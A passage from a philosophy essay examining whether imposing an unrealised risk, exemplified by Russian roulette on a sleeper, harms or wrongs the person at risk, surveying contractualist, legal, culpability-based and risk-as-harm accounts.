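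In *Risking Future Generations* (2018), Kumar uses Scanlon's theory to argue that adopting policies that endanger later generations often wrongs the people in them. His earlier work applies the same approach to individuals. On the definition Rowe takes from a 2015 article, one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone with the standing to be owed a justification. Maheshwari describes a related idea in a 2003 paper. The idea is that the person who imposes the risk frustrates the victim's legitimate expectations about how he should behave.

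"Expectation" here means what Target was entitled to expect, not what she predicted, since she was asleep and wasn't expecting anything. A customer is entitled to expect honest scales even in a shop where she knows the owner cheats. Kumar's interest in future people supports this reading, since people who do not exist yet have no expectations in the psychological sense. His article also takes up the non-identity problem. Some policies affect who is born as well as how people live. The people who suffer from such a policy would not otherwise have existed, so they can hardly say it made them worse off. If they still have a complaint, it cannot rest on a comparison with the life they would have had without the policy.

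This explains better than closeness or normalcy why the complaint belongs to Target. Shooter made a decision about Target's life without giving any weight to the objections Target could have raised. She could not have justified even one round to Target, except perhaps in some bizarre emergency. She had already failed Target in this way before the hammer fell, and the empty chamber didn't change that.

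Contractualists also face the problem of low-risk roulette. Smith notes that one well-known version of the theory makes the strength of a person's complaint depend on the probability of the harm, and he includes Kumar among those who measure risk this way. Target's complaint against a one in 600,000 chance of death would then be 600,000 times weaker than her complaint against certain death. With enough revolvers, it would be no stronger than the neighbour's complaint about the toast. The river case is again a problem, because if we choose whichever option gives the strongest complaint to the fewest people, or the weakest maximum complaint, we prefer exposing a million people to a one in a million risk each to exposing one person to a one in a thousand risk.

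A contractualist could reply that we should compare principles rather than single acts. A principle against every activity as dangerous as making toast would rule out cooking, heating and most travel, and Target would lose as much by it as anyone. A principle against playing roulette on people, with any number of revolvers, would deprive people only of the fun of the game. Target can therefore reasonably accept her neighbour's toast and reject Shooter's game, even when her chance of dying is the same. I find no comparable answer in the threshold view, on which only the odds matter. But the contractualist reply makes the reason for the risk matter a great deal, and a defender would have to explain why Shooter's fun never becomes a good enough reason, however much of it there is.

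The explanation may also be circular. If Target's expectation is legitimate because Shooter had a duty not to play, the expectation cannot explain why Shooter had that duty. Contractualists avoid the circle by basing the expectation on which principles people could reasonably reject. But the reason Target could reasonably reject a principle that permits roulette is that somebody might kill her under it.

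### Explaining the risk by the killing

Asked why Shooter acted wrongly, most people would immediately say that she could have killed Target. Parr and Slavny think philosophers should take this answer more seriously. If it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and this seems true whether the act is wrong because of harm, lost autonomy or anything else. They object that people who explain the wrongness of imposing risk by a special harm or a special loss of autonomy miss this connection, and that neither explanation works in a deterministic world, where the way Shooter spun the cylinder would already have settled that the gun would not fire.

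Parr and Slavny call their theory the Buck-Passing Account. As Maheshwari quotes it, risking an act is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act itself wrong. If killing Target would be wrong because it would violate her right to life, then playing roulette on her is wrong because it makes that violation more likely. The account requires no extra harm, and it makes the explanation of what is bad about risk part of the explanation of what is bad about killing.

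Maheshwari agrees with the general approach, which she calls Unificationism, but has two objections to this version, the Buck-Passing Account. First, suppose a killer's intention is part of what makes a killing wrong. Shooter plays for fun, and playing does not make her any more likely to form an intention to kill. If she did intend to kill Target, that intention would make the game wrong directly, and its probability would be irrelevant. The account does fit someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to form the intention. Second, she argues that the account may be empty. Risking wrongfully killing someone is more or less the same as raising the probability that one will wrongfully kill them, so we learn only that risking is wrong because it is risking.

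Maheshwari's alternative, the Simple Account, is that when it is wrong to risk killing, it is wrong directly because killing is wrong. Thomson's difficulty was that it seems odd to explain the wrongness of Shooter's act by the wrongness of a killing that never took place. Maheshwari answers by distinguishing particular moral facts from general ones. There is no fact that Shooter wrongfully killed Target, but it was a fact throughout the night that killing is wrong. She compares Shooter to someone who tries to do something wrong and fails, since we judge an unfinished act by what it could have become. This explanation works equally well if the gun is a fake and Shooter doesn't know it.

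Maheshwari's objection about intentions seems right, but her charge of emptiness is less convincing. Explanations in ethics have to stop somewhere, and one can equally ask her why a general truth about killing should count against an act that kills nobody. Both theories explain why a risk is wrong when it is wrong, but neither distinguishes the risk of Russian roulette from the risk of making toast, because killing one's neighbour is just as wrong with a toaster as with a revolver. We would still need closeness, normalcy or a contractualist principle to determine which risks people may impose.

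As they stand, these theories show that Shooter did something wrong, but not that Target has a complaint. Raising the probability of violating Target's right to life does not yet violate any right of hers, and "killing is wrong" does not mention a victim. Maheshwari aims to explain why the act is wrong, and she allows that other accounts may add further reasons, including ones about what the act did to the person at risk.

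Her approach has a natural extension. Killing is wrong, and it also wrongs the person killed. So perhaps risking killing someone wrongs that person, because killing her would wrong her. The extension gives sensible results in other cases. If smashing a unique fossil that nobody owns wrongs no one, then juggling with it wrongs no one either.

But the step needs an argument. Suppose a man has promised to repay a loan on Friday. On Thursday he bets the money on a horse. The horse wins, and he repays the loan on time. Failing to pay would have wronged the lender. Some people will say that risking it wronged her too, and others will say that he was foolish but she got everything he owed her. If the second answer could be right, we can't assume that risking a wrong to someone always wrongs her. Contractualists have the advantage here, because the duty they describe was a duty to Target from the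 start. They can also use Maheshwari's point that the objection Target could have made to the game is mostly that it might kill her.

### What Shooter would owe an unharmed Target

If Shooter wronged Target, she owes Target something that she doesn't owe everybody else. If she merely acted wrongly, she has good reason to repent and reform, but Target has no special claim to hear about it. The most natural thing to owe Target is an apology. Shooter would be acknowledging that Target was entitled to better treatment, even if no damage was done. But Target would have to learn what happened, and the news might be the first thing that clearly harms her.

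Adar and Perry discuss Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical checks, but he had no symptoms, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected his claims. Adar and Perry think he should have been able to sue over the exposure itself. In negligence law, a defendant owes the claimant a duty of care and breaches it by acting carelessly, even before anyone gets hurt. Denying a remedy until someone is hurt comes close to permitting people to breach their duties as long as they pay for any damage.

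Unlike Buckley, who knew about the asbestos, Target knows nothing of the risk, but Adar and Perry hold that a victim's ignorance does not make the conduct any less wrongful. Some of their reasons for taking exposure to risk seriously, including fear and burdensome precautions, do not apply if Target never knows. The breach of duty remains, as does a kind of inequality. Someone who exposes another person to an unreasonable risk takes more freedom than they are entitled to and leaves the other person with less safety. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib has insisted that without an injury there is no sufferer to whom anyone could be liable. Claimants can be hard to identify when pollution drifts over a city, but in Roulette the sleeper is the only possible claimant.

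Adar and Perry discuss several remedies that do not require harm. An injunction, a court order to stop, suits a continuing danger such as Buckley's but would be useless against Shooter, who never plays again. Nominal damages fit better. Courts already award these trivial sums for some harmless wrongs, including trespass, and their purpose is to have a public institution recognise that the defendant wronged this claimant. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski*, the Supreme Court confirmed that courts can award them for a violation of a constitutional right even after the violation has ended.

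A token sum seems an inadequate response to Russian roulette, but American courts can also award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and Shooter's conduct would surely qualify. In judging whether such an award is too large, the Supreme Court has compared it with the actual or potential harm. Here the potential harm was death. If Shooter had played to win a bet, a court could also order disgorgement, which would make her hand over the winnings.

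Adar and Perry also consider, more cautiously, damages in proportion to the risk. Suppose a court values a death at £6 million. Shooter would owe £1 million for one ordinary round, but £10 for a round with 100,000 revolvers. That sum might be about right for Adar and Perry's purpose, which is to deter people from taking risks that are not worth it. But it has the same defect as a probability threshold if it is used to measure how badly Shooter treated Target.

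Compensation is more controversial. Adar and Perry rule it out because it restores people to the position they were in before the wrong, and Target is already in that position. But McCarthy argues that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even if the risk does no harm. Rowe thinks that anyone who denies that risk is harmful may have to give up the idea that compensation requires a loss. If so, the payment would have to make up for the wrong itself, and it is not obvious how to calculate it.

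Target could also run out of time to sue. The period for bringing a negligence claim normally begins when the harm occurs. Adar and Perry expect that if courts dropped the requirement of harm, the period would begin as soon as the defendant acted. Unless courts made an exception for unknowing victims, Target's right to sue could expire without her ever learning that she had it.

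## The view that only the shooter's fault is at issue

Nominal damages and an apology make sense only if Shooter wronged Target. In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, Hurd (2003) argues that people who endanger others without hurting them have not wronged them. Parts of the argument appeared in her 1996 article "The Deontology of Negligence". Applied to Roulette, her view implies that Target lost nothing and has no complaint, and that people find the story horrifying because of Shooter.

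### No harm, no foul

Hurd responds to the legal theorist George Fletcher, who held that everyone is entitled to roughly the same security. On his theory, people who expose their neighbours to more danger than their neighbours expose them to owe compensation if someone gets hurt. Hurd questions why compensation should depend on an injury. If the injustice is unequal security, it begins when a neighbour brings home an ocelot, even if the ocelot never mauls a child. Fletcher should therefore support taxing people for the risks they impose, whatever the outcome.

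Hurd rejects such a tax because she thinks an unknown danger that causes no injury leaves no one worse off. To be hit with an unknown risk, she writes, "is not to be hit at all". Suppose someone walks under a heavy safe hanging over the pavement. The safe doesn't fall, and she never learns it was there. Her life seems to have gone no worse than if she had taken another street.

This position rests on the view that if the physical world is deterministic, at least on the scale of safes and revolvers, every event has a probability of either one or zero, and a judgement of risk only summarises what somebody knows. Hurd grants that there are objective frequencies, but sees no principled way to decide which ones to compare. For example, a court could look at rottweiler bites, dog bites or injuries of any kind. This is a serious problem for a court comparing everything two neighbours do to each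 other, but a milder one when judging the risk from a revolver with six chambers.

Hurd uses the maxim "No harm, no foul" to take the further step from "Target lost nothing" to "Shooter did her no wrong". She uses "wrongdoing" only for the infliction of unjustified harm on another person, and treats culpability as a separate matter. Shooter inflicted no harm and so did no wrong, but she is culpable because she would have violated Target's right to life if the gun had fired. Hurd admits that people don't ordinarily use "wrongdoing" this way, but she recommends the usage to legal theorists so that they can judge the actor and the act separately. On Hurd's view, the state may still have good reason to punish Shooter, but Target has nothing to sue for.

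The maxim is the weak point. The neighbour who forgot to water the garden did no damage but still let Target down. Hurd says that tort law has never awarded damages for risk alone, but nominal damages for trespass show that the law does not always follow the maxim. One can therefore accept everything Hurd claims about the hanging safe and still think Shooter breached a duty to Target. And if "wrongdoing" means inflicting unjustified harm, the maxim is true by definition and does not settle whether Target has a complaint.

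### Blame without an outcome

Hurd leaves open what exactly Shooter's fault consists in. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009) offer an answer in *Only Culpability, Not Resulting Harm, Affects Desert*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*. They argue that someone who knowingly risks harming others shows how much she respects them and their interests. If she shows too little concern, she deserves punishment, and she deserves the same punishment whether or not the harm occurs.

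*Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, Simons's review of the book, sets out the rule behind this view. People should take only those risks that, by their own estimate, are outweighed by the interests they are trying to advance. Shooter accepted a one in six chance of killing Target for some excitement. By this rule, she deserves the same punishment as if she had killed Target.

The book acknowledges that its view conflicts with common intuitions, and it offers cases that support the view. In one that Simons describes, twenty people each fire a rifle at a victim in order to join a gang. They know that only one rifle holds a live round, but not which. Whose rifle it was seems not to affect how much each deserves. The book also raises the question of why lucky good results do not reduce blame if bad results increase it. If the click of Shooter's revolver had woken Target in time to smell a gas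 leak and save the whole house, nobody would think better of Shooter for that.

Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, disagrees. He argues that luck affects everything people do, and that those who choose culpably take the chance of having to answer for whatever harm follows. He would punish a Shooter who killed Target more severely than one who did not. But he too would allow the state to punish a culpable choice that caused no harm, so this dispute does not affect whether the Shooter in Roulette is culpable.

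Alexander and Ferzan's claim is about what people deserve, so it doesn't settle whether Shooter wronged Target. Someone could accept it and still think Shooter breached a duty to Target the moment she pulled the trigger. The view that only Shooter's fault is at issue (the fault view) therefore needs both Hurd's denial that Target suffered any wrong and an account like Alexander and Ferzan's of why Shooter deserves blame anyway.

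Their rule separates low-risk roulette from making toast better than a probability threshold does. Fun does not justify even a one in 600,000 chance of killing Target, whereas breakfast plausibly justifies a chance of one in billions. Under the rule, even the smallest risk counts if the person's purpose is bad enough. Simons points out that this would make a criminal of a man who walks through a crowd solely in the hope that somebody will bump into him and get hurt. The result is startling, but it fits the low opinion most people have of the man in Smith's example who switches on his toaster purely to endanger his neighbour.

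The man who plays low-risk roulette to earn a slice of toast is a harder case. With enough revolvers, the rule treats him like anyone who uses a toaster, though he seems to behave much worse. Alexander and Ferzan would have to say either that this reaction is mistaken or that whether someone shows insufficient concern depends on more than risks and reasons.

### A culpable choice and a bad character

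Neither Hurd nor Alexander and Ferzan infer from Shooter's fault that she is a bad person whose character the round merely revealed. A person is culpable for a choice she makes at a particular time, whereas a vice such as callousness is a lasting trait.

Suppose Target has two housemates. One is gentle and considerate all her life, except for one night when, in a strange mood, she plays a round of Russian roulette on Target. The other would gladly do the same any night but never gets hold of a revolver. The second housemate probably has the worse character, and Target would be wise to move out if she knew. But only the first has to answer for playing a round, and she would still have to even if she had reformed by the next morning.

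Ferzan and Alexander (2011) argue in *Results don't Matter* that people are blameworthy if and only if they choose to risk harm for insufficient reasons. Vices such as cruelty help explain why people make such choices, but the state does not punish the vices themselves. Character matters more when a person made no such choice. *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011) lists defects of character among the standard grounds for blaming people who never noticed the danger they were creating. Shooter knew what she was doing, so blaming her does not require examining her character.

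Walen shows that choice and character are harder to keep apart than this suggests. Suppose Shooter sincerely believes that a moment's fun is worth a one in six chance of Target's death. Alexander and Ferzan would excuse a mistake about the facts, such as taking the revolver for a toy, but not a mistake about how strong her reasons were. Walen replies that a thoroughly callous person cannot change her sense of what matters at the moment of acting, just as a forgetful person cannot notice what she has forgotten. Alexander and Ferzan concede in a footnote that they merely assert the difference. If Walen is right, they must either excuse the most callous Shooter or blame her partly for her character. Walen would do neither, and would extend blame to people who carelessly underestimate a danger.

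### Varying the fault and the danger

Roulette combines a fault with a danger, so it cannot tell us which of the two people are reacting to. Three variations separate them.

In Blanket, Target is staying with friends and has left a blanket rolled up in her bed. Shooter mistakes it for her in the dark and plays one round on it. In Sleepwalker, a guest sleepwalking for the first time picks up a revolver with one loaded chamber, points it at the sleeping Target and pulls the trigger. We can suppose that nobody was careless in leaving the gun there. In Unloaded Gun, a housemate who is cleaning an antique revolver checks that it is empty and tests the trigger while Target sleeps next door. The gun doesn't fire in any of these cases, and Target never learns what happened.

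| Case | Fault? | Danger? | Target is harmed | Target is wronged but not harmed | Only fault is at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette | Yes | Yes | Harm | A complaint | Shooter is culpable |
| Blanket | Yes | No | No loss of safety, but an affront to dignity | Depends on where the duty comes from | Shooter is equally culpable |
| Sleepwalker | No | Yes | Loss of safety, but no affront to dignity | Probably no complaint | Nobody is culpable |
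| Unloaded Gun | No | No | No harm | No complaint | Nobody is culpable |

Those who think that Target was harmed disagree about the middle rows. If she lost her safety, or the satisfaction of a desire to be safe, then the sleepwalker harmed her as much as Shooter did in Roulette, and the round played on the blanket did not harm her. Placani's appeal to dignity gives the opposite results, at least if one can affront someone who is not in the room.

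Blanket also divides those who think that Target was wronged. On Smith's account, Shooter infringes no right of Target's, because a bullet fired into an empty bed could not easily have killed someone across town. But if the duty depends on whether Target is hurt in some nearby possible world, then whether Shooter breached it may depend on how close Target came to staying home that night, which seems a strange basis for her complaint. A contractualist can say that Shooter wronged Target by being willing to risk her life for a reason that Shooter could never have justified to her. Sleepwalker causes less disagreement, because a sleeping man is not deciding how to treat anyone, so it is hard to see how he could breach a duty.

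On the fault view, Blanket and Roulette are morally the same. Simons reports that Alexander and Ferzan accept this result in a similar case. They hold that a driver who takes a blind bend much too fast deserves the same punishment whether he kills the people in an oncoming car, just misses them, or meets an empty road.

That seems right about Shooter, since learning that the bed was empty gives nobody a reason to think better of her. But if the bed was empty, Target did not have a narrow escape. In Sleepwalker she did, and she would shudder if she heard about it, although nobody would be to blame. People's horror at Roulette seems to combine fear for Target with anger at Shooter. The fault view directly explains the anger, and its supporters can explain the fear as a response to what nearly happened, without saying that the escape was itself bad for Target.

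### Force used on Target's behalf

Smith counts the permissibility of using force against a roulette player as a sign that the game infringes the victim's rights. McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, describes people who have acted in such a way that killing them would neither wrong them nor violate their rights. Philosophers call such people liable to defensive force. On the fault view, Shooter may have made herself liable by her culpable choice, whether or not she was violating Target's rights. Ferzan defends a view of this kind in "Culpable Aggression". Jonathan Quong, by contrast, bases liability on treating others with less respect than they are due and denies that culpability matters. Christie, in *Mortal Mistakes*, argues that Quong has no good grounds for denying it. Shooter would presumably be liable on either theory.

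But Shooter's culpability is not enough to justify using force against her. Suppose a visitor knows that there is only a blanket in the bed. Shooter is just as culpable as before, but the visitor may not break her arm to stop her, because he would not be defending anyone. Frowe, who works on the ethics of self-defence, says that force counts as defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat. Fault isn't necessary either. A visitor who found the sleepwalker aiming at Target could surely knock the gun out of the sleepwalker's hand, even if this bruised him.

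Fault alone cannot explain why defensive force is permissible, but supporters of the fault view also accept that Target has a right not to be killed. A visitor who sees Shooter raise the revolver has good reason to think she may be about to violate that right, and he acts on Target's behalf to prevent it. Shooter's fault helps explain why the visitor may harm her more than he could harm the sleepwalker. The fault view can therefore account for defensive force without a separate right against risk.

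One more variation supports this explanation. Suppose the visitor saw the cylinder stop and knows that the chamber under the hammer is empty. If Target has a very stringent right that nobody play roulette on her, he would apparently be allowed to break Shooter's arm to protect that right, even though he knows she will survive either way. That seems excessive, though he might well be justified in grabbing Shooter's wrist. In the original case, then, serious force seems justified because the visitor has reason to fear that Shooter will kill Target. A defender of the further right could reply that the force must also be proportionate to the harm averted, but then the permission to break Shooter's arm in the original case is no longer much evidence that the right exists.

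### Resentment and apology

Resentment is harder for the fault view to explain. If the story came out, a neighbour could be indignant about what Shooter did, but Target could resent it as something done to her, and only Target could accept an apology or forgive Shooter. If the whole problem lies in Shooter's choice, it is unclear why these responses should belong to Target in particular.

A supporter can answer that Shooter's disregard was directed at Target. Anyone who shows too little concern shows it for someone, and Shooter showed too little for Target's life. She resents that disregard, and she is the obvious person to receive the apology.

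The four cases give this answer a good deal of support. If Target heard about the blanket, she would resent Shooter almost as much as in Roulette. She would also expect an apology, even after hearing that she had been across town at the time. But she would have no reason to resent the sleepwalker. He would probably say he was sorry, but only to express regret, which in Walen's view is the most that people owe even when they faultlessly cause real harm. Resentment and apology therefore seem to depend on fault rather than danger. That counts against any version of the wronging view on which Target has no complaint about the blanket.

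Walen also doubts that people who escape unhurt need much redress. "It is the harm that makes the victim", he writes, and when someone carelessly endangers us and nothing happens, we are normally satisfied with telling them to take more care. But he is writing mainly about people who neither intend harm nor act with gross disregard for the victim's status as someone with a right not to be harmed. Shooter's disregard was about as gross as it could be, and few people in Target's place would be satisfied with telling her to take more care.

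The fault view has difficulty explaining what Shooter would be apologising for. If she had only thought that Target's life was worth less than a moment's fun, her attitude would still have been directed at Target, but a formal apology for it would be odd. An apology is called for because Shooter acted on that attitude. If she owed it to Target not to do so, then she breached a duty to Target, and the fault view becomes the contractualist version of the view that Target was wronged. If she owed Target no such thing, Target has no better claim to an apology than the neighbour has.

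Hurd could accept that Shooter failed Target in some way but reserve the word "wrong" for cases in which somebody gets hurt. The disagreement with the contractualist would then be largely about wording, but a legal difference would remain. Hurd would have only the criminal law deal with Shooter, while Adar and Perry would let Target sue Shooter.

A different case might still separate fault from danger. Shooter plays her round against a closed bedroom door. She knows that one of her three housemates is asleep behind it and doesn't care which. It happens to be Target. Shooter's disregard extended to all three equally, so if directed disregard explains resentment, they all have the same complaint. But the gun was pointing only at Target. If this gives her a stronger complaint, the danger contributes something that Shooter's fault does not. A supporter of the fault view can insist, without absurdity,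 that all three should be equally angry and that Target is merely more shaken.

The appeal to directed disregard is also less useful when the danger comes from carelessness. In *Negligence in the Air*, Hurd and Moore argue against the idea that a careless person is negligent only with respect to certain people and certain harms. If they are right, someone can be at fault for a danger without being at fault towards anyone in particular, so a person who unknowingly escaped it could not claim that the fault was directed at her.

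## Whether an empty chamber can make anyone worse off

People who think that Shooter harmed Target disagree about whether she lost the satisfaction of a desire, a safe option, her dignity or her safety. But their accounts all require that the trigger pull made her worse off even though the chamber was empty. Rowe doubts that a probability can make anyone worse off. His Interference Objection is that a risk of harm cannot, in itself, interfere with a person's interests, and so cannot set them back. He supports it with two cases, one in which the risk exists only in somebody's beliefs and one in which it exists in the world.

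### The blank cartridge

The first case is the one in which Beth, aiming at Adam on his park bench, has unknowingly loaded a blank. Even if it had gone off, he would have been unhurt. (The smoke, Rowe adds, would have helped to convince Beth that she had shot him.)

The one-in-six risk to Adam was only a measure of Beth's confidence. Rowe concludes that a risk of this kind cannot harm anyone, because a belief cannot by itself damage another person's interests.

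Rowe considers the objection that people have interests outside their own bodies and minds, and cites Thomas Nagel, who thought that much of a person's life takes place beyond both. A friend's betrayal, for example, may be a misfortune even for someone who never feels its effects. Having safe options may be another such interest. Rowe answers that a hidden trap does make a path unsafe, but Beth's belief doesn't make the bench unsafe. If Adam noticed the gun, he might get scared and leave, but then his awareness would be harming him, and the risk would no longer be pure.

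Stefánsson points out in a footnote that some things in other people's minds do seem to matter to us, and that Adam may have a legitimate interest in Beth loving him. So the fact that something is in Beth's head does not show that it can't affect Adam's interests. But in the case of love, Adam cares about the attitude itself. He has no similar stake in the odds Beth assigns to killing him. He might mind her willingness to act on those odds, but that concern leads back to Placani's appeal to dignity.

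The blank is most awkward for Oberdiek, who measures risk by a reasonable person's evidence. He could reply that evidence differs from belief. If the box said "live rounds", it supported Beth's estimate even if she never read it. But a misleading label cannot make a park bench dangerous any more than a false belief can.

### The lottery machine

In the second case, Deadly Bingo, Beth's machine will fire a real bullet at Adam if ball 13 of twenty comes out. Another ball comes out, and Adam never learns of the machine. Rowe asks when the harm would have begun if the machine did harm him.

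He thinks it can only have begun while the balls were tumbling. It can't have begun when Beth set the machine up, because there was no risk until she turned it on. Nor can it have begun when the ball came out, because the lottery was over by then. At that point, either the gun fires and Adam suffers an ordinary harm, or it doesn't and no risk remains.

To rule this out, Rowe imagines a perfect predictor who knows all the earlier causes and can work out which ball will come out. The predictor only observes and does not affect the machine. She tells a guardian who looks after Adam's interests that the ball will not be number 13. Rowe thinks the guardian would then pay nothing to have the risk removed, since for her the machine is no different from a gun she knows to be empty. But if the risk itself were harming Adam, the guardian would have a reason to pay something to stop it.

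Rowe has already argued that a risk in somebody's mind can't harm anyone. That argument also counts against the reply that no real guardian could know the result in advance, because the reply makes the harm depend on people's ignorance.

A more serious worry is that the test is circular, since the guardian lacks a reason to pay only if a bullet is all she should protect Adam from. Finkelstein seems to have made a similar complaint against Stephen Perry, who argued that in a deterministic world, full information would show from the outset which exposures will injure someone. According to a summary in *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013), a student law journal, she replied that this matters only if outcome-harms are the only harms that deserve compensation. The complaint is fair, but anyone who thinks safety is valuable in itself should be able to say what the guardian's money would buy when she knows that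 the gun won't fire and that Adam isn't afraid.

### The credence of an ideal reasoner

Stefánsson concedes to Rowe that, in a deterministic world, the objections work well against risk understood as somebody's belief or as a relative frequency. He proposes a different understanding, from the philosopher Richard Bradley. The objective probability of an event is the credence, or degree of belief, of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about the relevant facts as possible. No such reasoner needs to exist. Facts about the world determine what she would believe, which is why Stefánsson compares risk to temperature. So the risk is not merely Beth's belief, and the argument from the blank does not apply to it.

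This also lets Stefánsson say that the harm begins when Beth presses the start button, as long as pressing it creates a probability above zero that ball number 13 will come out.

His ingenious answer to the guardian test is that Rowe has not described a guardian who sees a genuine risk and rationally declines to remove it. If the predictor is certain that number 13 will not come out, then perfect prediction is possible. The ideal reasoner would therefore be certain too, and the objective probability of a shot is zero. Adam was never at risk, so the guardian keeps her money. If perfect prediction is impossible, Adam may well be at risk, but then the guardian doesn't know how the draw will end, and Rowe has not shown that she would refuse to pay.

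The guardian test does not refute the harm view, but it gives us little reason to accept it. A guardian who doesn't know the result would pay to avoid the risk because Adam might die. Suppose she would pay £6 million to save him from certain death and has no special dislike of gambling. Avoiding a one in twenty chance of his death is then worth £300,000 to her. If the risk is a further harm to Adam, she should offer more than that, and it is hard to say what the extra money would be for.

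### A cylinder that has already stopped

The reply also has a problem in Roulette. By the time Shooter pulled the trigger, the cylinder had stopped, and the chamber that the hammer would strike was empty. Nobody in the room knew this, but somebody could have found out by looking. A reasoner who was as well informed as possible would have known it and put Target's chance of dying at zero. So on Stefánsson's definition, Target faced no risk when Shooter pulled the trigger, and the trigger pull can't have harmed her by exposing her to one. This holds even if determinism is false and the spin was pure chance, because the spin was over before Shooter pulled the trigger.

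Perhaps Target was at risk a little earlier. Suppose Shooter spins the cylinder in the hallway, having firmly decided to go through with the game. If nobody could predict where the cylinder would stop, then while it turned, Target had a one in six chance of being killed. But in that case the harm was over before Shooter left the hallway, and Target was perfectly safe by the time Shooter reached the bed and aimed. Few people who think that Shooter harmed Target are thinking of the seconds when the cylinder was spinning.

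Even that requires the spin to be unpredictable. If being "as well informed as it is possible to be" includes knowing exactly how Shooter's thumb pushed the cylinder and how friction slowed it, then in a deterministic world there was never any risk in Roulette or in Deadly Bingo. Stefánsson says that his account works whether or not the world is deterministic, so it is more charitable to take "possible" to cover only what somebody could actually find out. On this reading, the tumbling balls in the lottery machine may be impossible to predict, because tiny differences in their positions grow with each collision. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a stationary revolver, which anyone could inspect with a torch.

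Bowen makes a related point in a footnote. Someone might suggest that if a risk comes true, the probability of harm must have been one all along. By the same reasoning, if the risk does not come true, the probability was zero, and being exposed to the risk did no harm.

There are other ways to keep Target's chance of dying at one in six. Stefánsson thinks that Humean chances, which the philosophers Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer have developed, would also answer Rowe. Roughly, these chances summarise patterns in what actually happens. Since about one round in six ends with a shot, a round can have a one in six chance of killing someone even if the laws of physics settle the result of each spin. Roulette is also dangerous on Bowen's nearby-worlds account, however predictable the cylinder's motion was.

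But on either of these approaches, the danger can exist even when someone can predict the outcome perfectly, so the guardian test applies again. Target's guardian could know both that this was a one in six gamble and that Target would survive it. If she still wouldn't pay to stop it, the danger doesn't seem to make Target worse off. The harm view therefore faces a dilemma. If perfect foresight removes the risk, then an ordinary round with an empty chamber carried no risk when Shooter pulled the trigger. If the risk remains despite perfect foresight, it is hard to see why someone with that foresight should want to remove it. Bowen avoids the dilemma because he uses nearby worlds to explain Target's rights and does not treat safety as part of her wellbeing.

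Suppose instead that pulling the trigger starts a device that fires only if a radioactive atom decays within the next minute, and that the chance of this is one in six. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, no further information would help anyone predict the outcome. Target would then be at risk, in Stefánsson's sense, for the whole minute. This is the best case for the view that risk itself is harmful. But it would be surprising if Target suffered a serious harm from the atomic gun and none from the revolver, when nobody involved could tell the difference. Rowe adds that people usually have no access to the objective risks they impose, so they would struggle to use a view based on those risks to decide how to act.

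### Two victims of the same shock

Another objection, about risks that come true, applies whichever kind of probability a defender has in mind. In Bowen's example, Threatener exposes one victim to a 0.5 chance of an electric shock and a second victim to a 0.25 chance of the same shock. If risk is harmful, a greater risk is presumably more harmful. Bowen supposes that the shock reduces either victim's wellbeing by 100 units, and that exposure to the risk reduces it by 100 units multiplied by the probability of the shock.

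| | Victim at 0.5 | Victim at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Loss if there is a shock, adding both harms | 150 | 125 |
| Loss if there is a shock that absorbs the risk-harm | 100 | 100 |
| Extra loss from the shock, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

A believer in risk-harm should expect the result in the first row. The second row is much harder to accept, because the victims received identical shocks, yet one supposedly suffered more harm. If compensation is proportionate to harm, Threatener would also owe the first victim more. Bowen thinks the result looks even stranger when nobody is to blame. If lightning injured two hikers in exactly the same way, a doctor who learned that one had been twice as likely to be struck would not conclude that this hiker was worse off.

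Bowen rejects the suggestion that people judge the victims equally harmed only because they are thinking of the shock and ignoring the risk. If that were right, he argues, the oddness should disappear when we ask which victim suffered more harm all things considered, and it doesn't. Finkelstein and Placani both believe in risk-harm but share the intuition that the victims' losses are equal, which supports his case.

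Bowen also describes a version in which the two harms differ in size. Suppose one person has a 0.2 chance of losing 100 units and another has a 0.5 chance of losing 80, and both risks come true. By the same formula, each has lost 120 units in total. The second person's greater risk offsets her smaller injury, so we would have to say that the two suffered equal harm.

Counting risk as a harm may also lead to an infinite regress, a problem Placani discusses and Finkelstein had already addressed. If the risk of a broken leg is a harm, then presumably the risk of being put at that risk is a harm too, and so on. Somebody whose leg broke at the end of a long chain of risks would then have suffered far more harm than somebody who simply broke a leg.

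### Letting the outcome absorb the risk

Finkelstein's solution, which Bowen quotes, is that the harm of the risk is "absorbed into the loss in welfare if the risk actually materializes". Each victim of the shock then loses 100 in total, as the third row of the table shows. Placani accepts this and compares risk-harm to a seed. Once a plant has grown from the seed, nobody counts both the plant and the seed. Similarly, if the harm occurs, it includes the risks that led to it, and if the harm doesn't occur, the risk-harm remains.

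Bowen objects that this arithmetic creates a different problem. The first victim would have lost 50 units from the risk alone and loses 100 with the shock, so the shock itself made her only 50 units worse off. The second victim would have lost only 25 from the risk, so the shock made her 75 units worse off. The same shock therefore did more harm to the person who was less likely to receive it. Bowen finds this even less plausible than the original problem.

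These figures are less absurd than they look, because absorption makes sense when a danger lowers the value of the same thing that the outcome would destroy. Suppose a house worth £100,000 has a one-in-two chance of being lost in a flood this year. Its price falls to £50,000 when buyers find out. If the flood comes, the owner loses another £50,000, or £100,000 in all. A neighbour's identical house has a one-in-four chance, so its price falls to £75,000, and the same flood costs her a further £75,000.

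But if the danger passes without a flood, the price returns to £100,000, and an owner who didn't need to sell has lost nothing. Finkelstein's view requires the loss to last, since she thinks passengers in the badly maintained plane are worse off even if it lands safely. If Target is like the homeowner, she suffered at most a brief fall in her prospects, which ended when the gun clicked.

Absorption also has strange implications for choices made before the outcome is known. Suppose a guardian can reduce a certain shock to a nine in ten chance of one. On Bowen's figures, the certain shock is a harm of 100. With the nine in ten chance, the victim suffers a harm of 100 if she is shocked and 90 if she escapes, so the average harm is 99. The guardian would have almost no reason to give her a one in ten chance of escaping. A defender could avoid this result by treating exposure as a much smaller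 harm, but the victim's escape would still be worth less than it seems to be.

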